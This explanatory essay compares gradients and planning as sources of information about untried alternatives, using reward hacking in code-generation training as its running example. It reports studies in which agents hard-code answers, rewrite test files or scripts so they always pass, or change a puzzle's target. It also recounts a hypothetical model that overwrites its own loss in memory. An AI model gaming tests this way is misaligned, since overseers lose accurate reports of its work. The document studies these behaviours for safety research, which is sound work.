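# Gradients and planning as two sources of information about untried alternatives

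## Background: training, acting and exploits

Gradients and planning both give a machine-learning system information about alternatives that nobody has tried. In training, a gradient gives the rate at which a model's score would change if each number inside the model were slightly different. When acting, a system can plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and taking the one that looks best. The comparison matters to AI safety because models sometimes score well by cheating, and a system can only cheat in ways that it has some means of finding.

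### How training works

A model is a mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. A straight line fitted to data has two parameters, its slope and intercept, while a large language model has billions. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, treats fitting a neural network as conceptually the same task as fitting a line. In Hanada's example, a model takes a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, represented as 30,000 numbers, and outputs 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number measuring how badly the model does on a set of labelled pictures. Hanada keeps some pictures out of training and uses them only to check the model afterwards, because a model trained on every available picture could have memorised them, and its perfect score would not be evidence that it could classify new ones.

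Training computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with more data.

A loss of this kind needs right answers to compare against. Language models can begin training this way because the next word in a text is the right answer to compare each guess with. A request like "write a program that sorts these records" has endlessly many right answers, so it is easier to let the model write something and then score it. That score is the reward, and reinforcement learning is training to raise the average reward. In this role, the model is a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. When a language model writes code, the action can be a whole program.

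Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the goal of such training as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

θ stands for the parameters, x for a problem drawn from a collection D, y for a program that the policy π writes for that problem, and R for the reward. So J is the average reward over problems and the programs the model tends to write for them. The usual reward for code is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

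*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the usual loop for raising J: draw a question, have the model generate several answers, let a checking program give each answer a 1 or a 0, and take a gradient step that makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. At each step, Li and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each of 64 problems, 1,024 in all, then updated the model once and used the updated model for the next step. After 768 steps the model had written about 786,000 programs, a tiny fraction of all possible programs.

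Other graders can replace the tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a learned model of people's preferences replaces the hand-written reward, while the training loop stays the same.

### Acting at run time

Run time is the period after training when the model acts, for example by reading a request, writing some code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. The parameters do not change during this period, so a message such as "test 7 failed" affects what the model does next only by becoming part of the text it is working from.

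A model can cheat while its parameters are fixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran finished models on software and research tasks and found that some modified the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

Training and acting overlap in reinforcement learning, which has to run the model to produce attempts to score. A training run therefore contains many short episodes of acting, in which the model can work out anything it could work out when acting after training.

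### The coding model and its tests

A coding model might work in a folder that contains a problem description, a file for the solution, a file of test cases, and a script that runs the solution against them. The reward is 1 if the script reports that every test passed. The model can solve the problem. It can also hard-code the answers by writing a program that recognises the inputs in the test file and prints the expected outputs. Or it can tamper with the tests by changing the expected answers in the test file or rewriting the script so that it always reports success.

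All of these earn the same reward from the script in the folder. They come apart only if somebody scores the work in another way:

| What the model does | Script in the folder | Clean copy of the same tests | Tests the model never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard-codes the visible answers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers with the tests | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) built almost exactly this folder from 154 hard programming-contest problems, kept back up to ten test cases per problem, and gave agents ten minutes on each. On the 145 problems with sound tests, blatant cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on one problem, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three, and Google's Gemini CLI altered the test file on one. The other nine problems had defective tests, most of which accepted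 a single arbitrary answer where the problem allowed many. On those, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems is a small sample and these models are now well out of date, so the rates mean little today, but hard-coding was much more common where honest work had little chance of earning the reward.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses that pattern. Its agents work on problems in which one expected value in the visible test file is wrong, and an explicit rule forbids special-casing inputs or altering tests. Every correct program fails one test, so an agent whose code passes every test has broken the rule, and there are no borderline cases to judge.

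### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure's designers wanted it to track. Motive is not part of the definition, so a model that hard-codes has produced an exploit whether it did so by habit or after careful thought.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines exploits in a way a computer can check. The task is to combine given numbers, each used once, into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression reaches the original target by the rules. An exploit is an attempt with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0. Two models trained on the proxy reward settled on different exploits. A model with 7 billion parameters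 rewrote the test so that it always returned True, while one with 3 billion left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach.

By this definition, a program is an exploit only if it is bad and still earns reward. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, Claude Code submitted about 30 programs that took shortcuts, such as searching exhaustively for very small inputs and printing 0 for everything else. About 24 of them failed the visible tests and earned nothing, so they were not exploits. Three others passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the contest's own test cases covered the possible inputs badly. Held-out tests are a better proxy for correctness than visible tests, but an incorrect program can still pass them.

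A much stricter grader does not remove the problem either. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) replaces tests with a program verifier, software that checks whether a program meets a formal specification for all inputs. A policy can cheat that too, most simply by instructing the verifier to assume what the proof should establish.

### When a proxy can part from the truth

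How good does a proxy have to be before exploits become impossible? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal answer. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

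$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the first reward and lowers the second. Suppose one coding model honestly solves 60% of its problems and another tampers with every test file. The script gives them scores of 0.6 and 1, but their true scores are 0.6 and 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one of the eight fixed choices of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

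If the robot may act at random, the reward and the owner's values can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine days in ten. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the first robot an average of 1 and the second 0.9, while the owner's values, which also count the kitchen, give them 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

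If policies can have a memory, two non-constant rewards that are unhackable must rank all policies the same way. Unhackability implies that some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A policy with a memory can toss a weighted coin once, at the start, to choose which of these two to follow. Under each reward, any other policy does exactly as well as a coin-tossing policy with some probability of choosing the best. If that probability differed between the two rewards, a coin with a probability halfway between the two values would beat the other policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So each policy has the same probability under both rewards, and since a higher probability means a higher expected reward, the two rankings match.

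The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, but its lesson applies to coding. Hardly any test suite ranks all possible behaviours exactly as its author would, so almost every test suite is hackable. Skalse and colleagues add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they regard their definition as arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that no training run would reach. In a later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from a base policy, such as the model before training, and require only that proxy and true reward correlate on what that policy does. They define reward hacking as what happens when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. This definition fits the coding model well, because passing tests and working code go together while tampering is rare, and optimising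 for passing tests can break that connection.

Both definitions are about which policies exist and how they rank. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path optimisation takes from one policy to the next. But which exploits appear depends on that path, and therefore on the information that guides optimisation.

### Three questions about a counterfactual

That information is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers have found counterfactual statements hard to analyze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) entry gives Nelson Goodman's example, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." That seems true of an ordinary dry match, but it is false if the room contained no oxygen, because the statement relies on many unstated background facts.

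Researchers who study causes make the list explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry defines the effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

where "do" means that something from outside sets X to that value without disturbing anything else that bears on Y. The formula has three blanks to fill in, and any counterfactual leaves the same three: what changes, how far it changes, and what stays fixed.

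The claim that the coding model would have earned the reward if it had edited the test file concerns a change to one action. Whether it is true depends on the size of the edit and on what stays fixed. Size matters because the reward is all or nothing. If the program fails five tests and the model changes the expected answer in only one of them to match the program's output, the reward stays at 0. It rises to 1 only when all five failures are gone, so a small edit can have no effect where a larger edit of the same kind has a big one. The claim also assumes that the grader will run the test file in the folder. If the grader runs a clean copy instead, the same edit earns nothing.

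Training and a trained model both depend on counterfactuals, but of different kinds. A gradient describes the effect of changing the parameters by an amount close to zero while the data and the grader stay fixed. A planner considers a different action, possibly one quite unlike anything the system has done before, and uses its model of the world to predict the result. The question is what each can learn this way, and which exploits it can then find. Suppose the coding model never edited a test file in hundreds of thousands of training attempts. It is not obvious that anything in the training loop could push it towards doing so, or that anything would stop the finished model from working out, on its first day of use, that an edit would be advantageous.

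## What a gradient says about changes that were not made

Each number in a gradient is a slope. The slope for the parameter θᵢ assumes that every other parameter stays where it was:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{L(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_i+h,\dots,\theta_n) - L(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)}{h}$$

The slopes also give a forecast for changing many parameters at once. Multiply each parameter's change by its slope, add up the products, and add the total to the current loss:

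$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)\cdot\delta$$

Here δ is the list of changes and ∇L(θ) is the gradient. The forecast is first-order because it uses the slopes at the starting point and ignores how they change along the way.

The gradient's forecast for a change δ is counterfactual, since nobody has run the model with parameters θ + δ, and it is exact only in the limit as δ shrinks to zero.

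Adding up the products also assumes that the changes do not interact. For example, a model with two parameters, a and b, might have the loss (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the loss is 1 and both slopes are zero, because changing either parameter alone leaves the product ab at 0. Setting both to 1 lowers the loss to 0, but the estimate from the gradient at the starting point is no change.

### Why the slopes are cheap

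The obvious way to find the slopes is to run the model once, then change one parameter slightly, run the model again, measure how much the loss changed, and repeat for each of the other parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that takes a billion and one forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model from input to loss.

The chain rule of calculus gives the same slopes with far less computation. Suppose a small model multiplies its input x by a to get h, then multiplies h by b to get its output, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer. With x = 2, a = 3, b = 0.5 and a right answer of 1, the forward pass gives h = 6, an output of 3 and a loss of 4.

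The slopes are calculated backwards from the loss. At an output of 3, the loss rises 4 times as fast as the output. The output rises by 6 for each unit added to b, because h is 6, so the slope for b is 4 × 6 = 24. The output rises by 0.5 for each unit added to h, so the slope for h is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Since h rises by 2 for each unit added to a, the slope for a is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.51 gives an output of 3.06 and a loss of 4.24, an increase of about 0.24, which matches the slope of 24 for b.

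The calculation for *a* reused the 4 from the end of the model. In a large network, every slope in an early layer likewise reuses the work done for later layers, and each operation in the forward pass adds a small, fixed amount of work to the backward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many parameters there are, although the computer must keep the intermediate values in memory. This saving depends on the loss being a single number, because finding the slopes of a thousand separate outputs would take a thousand backward passes.

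One backward pass predicts how any small change to the parameters would affect the loss, which is why training can use a gradient at every step. The prediction is reliable only near the current parameters. Further away, it can be badly wrong even when the loss has a single parameter.

### Two basins

Consider the loss

$$L(\theta) = (\theta^2-1)^2 + 0.3\,\theta$$

Suppose the graph of a loss function with one parameter, θ, has two valleys with a hill between them. At θ = 0.8 the loss is 0.370 and the slope is −0.852. Extending that slope in a straight line gives an estimated loss of 0.284 at θ = 0.9. The true loss there is 0.306, so the estimate gets the direction right but is slightly too low. At θ = −1, the same method gives an estimate of 1.90, but the true loss is −0.30, far lower than the loss at θ = 0.8.

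More detail about the starting point does not reliably fix this. The table adds the curvature at 0.8 (how fast the slope changes), then the third derivative (how fast the curvature changes).

| Change from θ = 0.8 | Slope only | With curvature | With third derivative | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step to 0.9 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| Jump to −1 | 1.90 | 7.86 | −10.80 | −0.30 |

Each added derivative improves the forecast over the short step, but the first two make the forecast over the jump much worse. Adding the fourth derivative would make both forecasts exact, but only because this function is a polynomial of degree four. For a neural network, no fixed number of derivatives would make the forecast exact.

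Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting at 0.8, with each step a tenth of the slope, it moves to 0.885, 0.932 and 0.951, then settles near 0.96, where the loss is 0.29. The lower minimum is near −1.04, where the loss is −0.31, but to get there descent would have to climb a hill where the loss is about 1.01. Every slope it computed was correct, but none gave any information about the far side of the hill.

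### What stays fixed

A gradient comes from one batch of data, so a change that lowers the average loss on that batch may raise the loss on other examples. Training deals with this by drawing new batches and taking many small steps. In reinforcement learning the parameters also affect which programs the model writes, so training estimates the gradient from the programs the model sampled. The imagined change to the parameters does not alter the tests or the script that runs them.

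The gradient also leaves out how a parameter change would alter later data and updates. At step 500, it gives only the change's effect on the loss at step 500. *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019), an essay on the kinds of influence that learning systems do and do not optimise, describes a consequence. Suppose a network answering a series of questions could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. The worse answer raises the loss on the earlier question, so the gradient there pushes against it. The gradient on the later question strengthens whatever parameters help answer it, whether or not they helped make it easy.

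Demski does not think this rules manipulation out. The same parameters could happen to do both jobs, and then the later gain would reinforce the earlier sacrifice. Demski calls this fragile, because other parts of the network that give the easy answer equally well share the benefit without making the sacrifice. Reinforcement learning differs because it tracks how actions earlier in an episode contribute to rewards later in it.

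### When the world reacts to the model

An ordinary gradient also leaves out the world's reaction to the model, which can change the data once the model is deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that can slow a side road by sending everyone leaving a concert down it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard form. Write 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The loss that matters to the person deploying it is

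$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example z. The parameters appear twice, once in the data and once in the model. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate the two by writing L(θ₁, θ₂) for the loss of model θ₁ on the data that model θ₂ brings about. The full slope is then a sum:

$$\frac{d\,PR}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}}_{\text{better fit to this data}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_2}}_{\text{change in the data}}$$

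with both terms taken at θ₁ = θ₂ = θ. Ordinary training uses the term on the left. It is a partial derivative, meaning a slope with the data frozen. The sum of both terms is the total derivative, which also includes the way the data would move.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts that the coin lands heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the forecast itself shifts the coin by an amount that depends on ε. With squared error as the loss, L(θ₁, θ₂) works out as

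$$L(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \tfrac14 - 2(\mu+\varepsilon\theta_2)\,\theta_1 + \theta_1^2$$

The partial derivative is 2θ₁ − 2(μ + εθ₂). Setting it to zero with θ₁ = θ₂ = θ gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. The total derivative is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), the performative optimum, where the loss is lowest after the data shift in response to the model.

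When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. If X = +1, it forecasts heads with probability 0.75, which matches the coin's actual probability. Its average loss is 0.1875. The model with the lowest average loss has θ = 0.333, so it forecasts 0.833 while the coin lands heads with probability 0.767. This forecast is too high, but the average loss is slightly lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Training on the total derivative would therefore teach the model to exaggerate, while training on the partial derivative stops at the accurate forecast, where that derivative is zero.

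Leaving out a term can therefore help keep models from manipulating people. Demski makes this point using "stop-gradient", which means letting the gradient pass through one route of influence and blocking it on another. A predictor trained this way is less accurate than it could be, which Demski thinks is right if the aim is to make beliefs fit the world and not the world fit beliefs.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the same trade-off for forecasters. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting honest beliefs. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, that when the forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never accurate. A forecaster who instead treats the outcome as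 fixed while adjusting the forecast, and repeats this as the outcome shifts, arrives at accurate forecasts under suitable conditions.

An accurate forecast can still be harmful to make. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether depositors will rush to empty a bank, and whose predictions affect what readers do. Under their formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce a bank run with exactly the predicted probability. Suppose the AI repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced, without aiming to cause or prevent a run. Starting from 50%, the forecasts fall towards 10%, but starting from 70%, they climb towards 90%.

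Ignoring how the data react to a model can also make the model perform badly on its own loss. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, the loss is θ times a data value whose average is a₁θ + a₀, so deploying the model moves the data. The best θ is −a₀/2a₁, but descent on the partial derivative, if it converges, ends at −a₀/a₁, twice as far from zero. The average loss there is 0, the same as at θ = 0. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable points converge to the parameters with the highest loss after the data react.

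Izzo and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates the missing term by deploying several models, recording how the data changes from one to the next, and using those differences to estimate how the data would respond to another change. The alternative is to model the reaction itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who knows the reaction well enough to simulate it can train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. An ordinary backward pass does not provide this information about how the world would respond.

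How reassuring the missing term is depends on what training produces. In the discussion below Demski's essay, Wei Dai objected that training on right answers could produce a model whose own goal is to make the recorded loss small. Such a model might give good answers for a long time and then, once it understood the computer it runs on well enough, overwrite the loss in memory. Another commenter replied that training would be more likely to produce simpler goals, since caring about a particular memory location requires a complicated model of the machine. Neither had evidence to settle the question. But Dai's scenario can occur even if the gradient contains no term for tampering, as long as the gradient favours a model that can work out the effect of tampering for itself. A slope computed on frozen data does not prevent that.

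### How well the forecasts hold in real networks

A gradient step moves the parameters by −η∇L, where η is the step size. The first-order forecast says that the loss will fall by η times the squared length of the gradient, so on this forecast no step ever raises the loss. Curvature makes the forecast less rosy. Let S be the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the curvature stays the same over the step, then

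$$\text{change in loss} \;\le\; -\,\eta\,\|\nabla L\|^2\left(1-\frac{\eta S}{2}\right)$$

which guarantees a fall only while S is below 2/η. In the two-basin example the curvature at 0.96 is about 7.06, so descent with a fixed step size above 0.283 cannot settle there. It overshoots the floor by more than it was off before.

Training can succeed at or just above this threshold, though for years people assumed that successful training stayed below it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks of many designs, computing each gradient on the whole training set to avoid noise from random batches. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered there or just above it. From then on, the loss went up and down over short stretches but fell over long ones. Someone forecasting from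 the gradient and the local curvature would have expected training to diverge quickly.

The gap matters in practice. Training VGG, an image-recognition network, so that every step lowered the loss would have required a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. That is about 50 times the 329 steps that training took at a step size of 0.16.

Why doesn't training blow up? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain it with the next derivative along. Suppose the parameters are bouncing from side to side across a steep valley, and are currently a distance x from the middle w̄, in the steepest direction u. The gradient at that point is approximately

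$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The middle term pushes the parameters back across the valley, which makes them bounce from side to side. Its effect averages out because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The effect of the last term does not average out, because x² is positive on both sides, and it pushes the parameters towards places where the valley is less steep. So the bouncing brings the sharpness back down.

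They turned this into an equation for the averaged path of training, which they call the central flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where σ²(t) is the average of x² at time t. In their test on a small image model, the path predicted by this equation stayed close to the real one for thousands of steps. The path that follows ∇L alone, with no penalty on sharpness, drifted further and further away. What descent does over a whole run therefore differs from what the loss gradient alone would lead one to expect, even when each gradient is exact.

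These experiments used the full training set, while large models train on random batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a similar regime with random batches, but there the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient settles at 2/η instead. The pattern also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the usual pattern disappears with a newer optimiser called Muon, for reasons that remain unclear.

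Researchers also use gradients to predict how a model's output would change if they altered its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Activation patching replaces the activations of one component with values from a different run, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and records how the output changes. This is a real intervention in the sense of the "do" formula, but it takes a new run for every component. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a first-order estimate, which multiplies the difference between each activation's new and old values by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, and one backward pass gives the slopes for every component.

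Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared this shortcut with real patching in language models. The shortcut did much better than the other fast methods they tried, but it produced false negatives in two kinds of cases, giving low scores to components that matter. They added a correction for each kind and a way to bound the probability that a false negative remains.

A slope near zero means only that a tiny change would have almost no effect, and a larger change could still matter. Many networks contain functions that flatten out at the extremes, such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At an input of 8, the sigmoid's output is about 0.9997 and its slope is about 0.0003. Changing the input to −8 takes the output almost to 0, but extrapolating from the slope gives a drop of only about 0.005.

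### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions apply the same idea to training data. They aim to estimate how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted for a little more or less, without retraining it. The classical version assumes that training reached a unique optimum. Real networks have many optima, and people usually stop training before reaching any of them, so the formula can involve dividing by zero. The interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the classical version works badly in practice.

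Practitioners patch the formula, replacing the curvature with an approximation G that is never negative and adding a small constant λ, called damping. The patched version long looked like a rough answer to the original question. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that it closely approximates the answer to a different question. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a paper on the influence of groups of examples, writes that question as a loss to minimise, starting from the trained parameters θ₀. For a single example i it is

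$$Q(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{v=1}^{N} D_v\big(\theta,\theta_0\big) + \varepsilon\,L_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

D_v measures how far the model's output on training example v has moved from what it was. The term εLᵢ gives example i a little extra weight, and the last term penalises moving the parameters. Near θ₀, the D terms behave like ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀG(θ − θ₀), so setting the slope of Q to zero gives

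$$\theta-\theta_0 \approx -\,\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\theta_0)$$

and this is the patched formula. The question is how the finished model would shift if it had to change its treatment of one example while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they were. It is not how a model trained from the start without that example would turn out.

The two-basin loss shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Suppose the term 0.3θ is the contribution of one training example, and we remove it. At the minimum near 0.96 the curvature is 7.06, so the local formula predicts a shift of 0.3/7.06 = 0.042, to about 1.003. The true minimum nearby is at exactly 1, so the prediction is very accurate. But a new run without the example, started at θ = −0.5, would end up at −1. No local formula could predict that, because it depends on where the new run starts.

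### How far small steps can go

The number of parameters is one reason to doubt that gradient training is confined to a small neighbourhood of its starting point. If each of a billion parameters has a slope of a millionth and moves by a thousandth in the direction that lowers the loss, the predicted fall in the loss is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 1. That is a large fall, even though each parameter barely moves, and training takes many thousands of steps.

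Extra parameters can also open a way round a hill. Add a second parameter φ to the two-basin example:

$$L(\theta,\varphi) = (\theta^2+\varphi^2-1)^2 + 0.3\,\theta$$

When φ = 0, this is the old function, with its two basins in the same places. Once φ can vary, the hill remains but blocks only the direct route, because the valley is now a ring around it that slopes gently down from the worse basin to the better one. If φ starts at 0.01, descent with small steps first moves toward the old trap near 0.96. The loss there curves slightly downward in the φ direction, so φ grows, slowly at first, and the parameters move around the ring to −1.04 without the loss ever rising.

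Real networks have something like this ring. *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) credits two 2018 papers with finding mode connectivity, the existence of simple paths of low training error between separately trained solutions. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss connecting many such solutions. These results show that the paths exist, but not that ordinary training follows them, and where the loss is nearly constant along a path, the gradient gives almost no push in either direction. Still, trained networks often don't sit in isolated minima, so a trap found in a one-dimensional example is poor evidence about a network with a billion parameters.

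A small step in the parameters can also be a big step in behaviour. The same parameters process every input, so an update made for one example changes the outputs for all the others. If f(x) is some output of the model on input x, and training takes one step of size η on an example z, the first-order forecast for the change in that output is

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x) \approx -\,\eta\;\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

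The change is large when the two gradients point along the same line, whether or not x and z look related to a person. In principle, anyone could compute this change for any x they thought of. But training computes only the gradient of its own loss on its own batch, so people don't find out about a side effect unless they look for it.

Emergent misalignment is a striking side effect of this kind, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrow set of examples) worsens its behaviour in areas the examples didn't cover. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security holes also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

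Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the damage varies so much from question to question. They compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that the shift on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on the unrelated test questions, so the narrow training seems to have changed something that both kinds of input share. They could also predict how well aligned a model's answer to a test question would be after fine-tuning, using activations recorded beforehand while the model read only that question. The variation therefore depends partly on how the original model already represented the questions.

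They also tried changing the learning schedule, hoping that training would find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage. None of the schedules produced a strong example of one. This is weak evidence that no such solution exists, since they tried a limited set of schedules on one narrow task. But even if one exists, the training loss alone gave no reason to prefer it, because the loss was computed on the narrow examples and did not measure answers to the other questions.

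## Learning from rewards when most actions are never tried

On the examples it covers, an ordinary training loss gives a lot of information about answers the model did not give. A language model predicting the next word gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the right word. Its slope for word k's score is then

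$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the right word}\\ p_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three words have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the text contains the third. The slopes on their scores are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, so a step of gradient descent lowers the first two scores and raises the third, whether or not the model would ever have guessed the third word. Even if the right word had a probability of 0.0001, the slope on its score would be −0.9999, almost as steep as it can be.

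When a coding model writes a program and a test script returns 0, training gets one number about that program and no hint of which program would have returned 1. Researchers call this feedback evaluative, in contrast to instructive feedback, which gives the correct answer. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that methods without a model of their environment can learn only about the actions they took.

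### Deriving the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning still needs a gradient, and the choice of program does not have one. A program is a discrete choice, and as Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) remark in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, an agent cannot decide "yes" a little bit more. The probability of each program does vary smoothly with the parameters, though, and so does the average reward J. For a single problem, J is a sum over every possible program y:

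$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$$

Nobody can score every program in this sum. The way out is to turn it into an average over programs that the policy does write. Calculus gives ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π is the same as π∇log π, and

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

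Training can now sample some programs, score them, multiply each reward by the gradient of that program's log probability, and average the results. This is the REINFORCE estimator. It is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true gradient, and it treats the grader as a black box, using only the score it returns.

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. If every reward were 100 points higher, each batch would push hard towards whatever programs it happened to contain, good or bad, and the useful differences would emerge only after a great many batches. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from each reward:

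$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Subtracting b leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities add up to 1. The average of ∇log π is the sum of ∇π over all programs. This sum is the gradient of 1, which is zero. When b is close to the average reward, programs that do better than usual become more likely and programs that do worse become less likely.

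Common methods for language models take the baseline from other answers to the same question. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) compares two of them. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the answers, including the one being scored, and divides by the spread of the rewards. If all 16 answers to a question fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals its baseline and neither method learns anything from the question.

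When exactly one of the 16 answers succeeds, both methods push towards it and away from the other 15. The push is proportional to 0.0625 under RLOO and to 0.242 under GRPO, nearly four times as much. So on a question where honest work always fails, a single exploit in the group would get a strong push.

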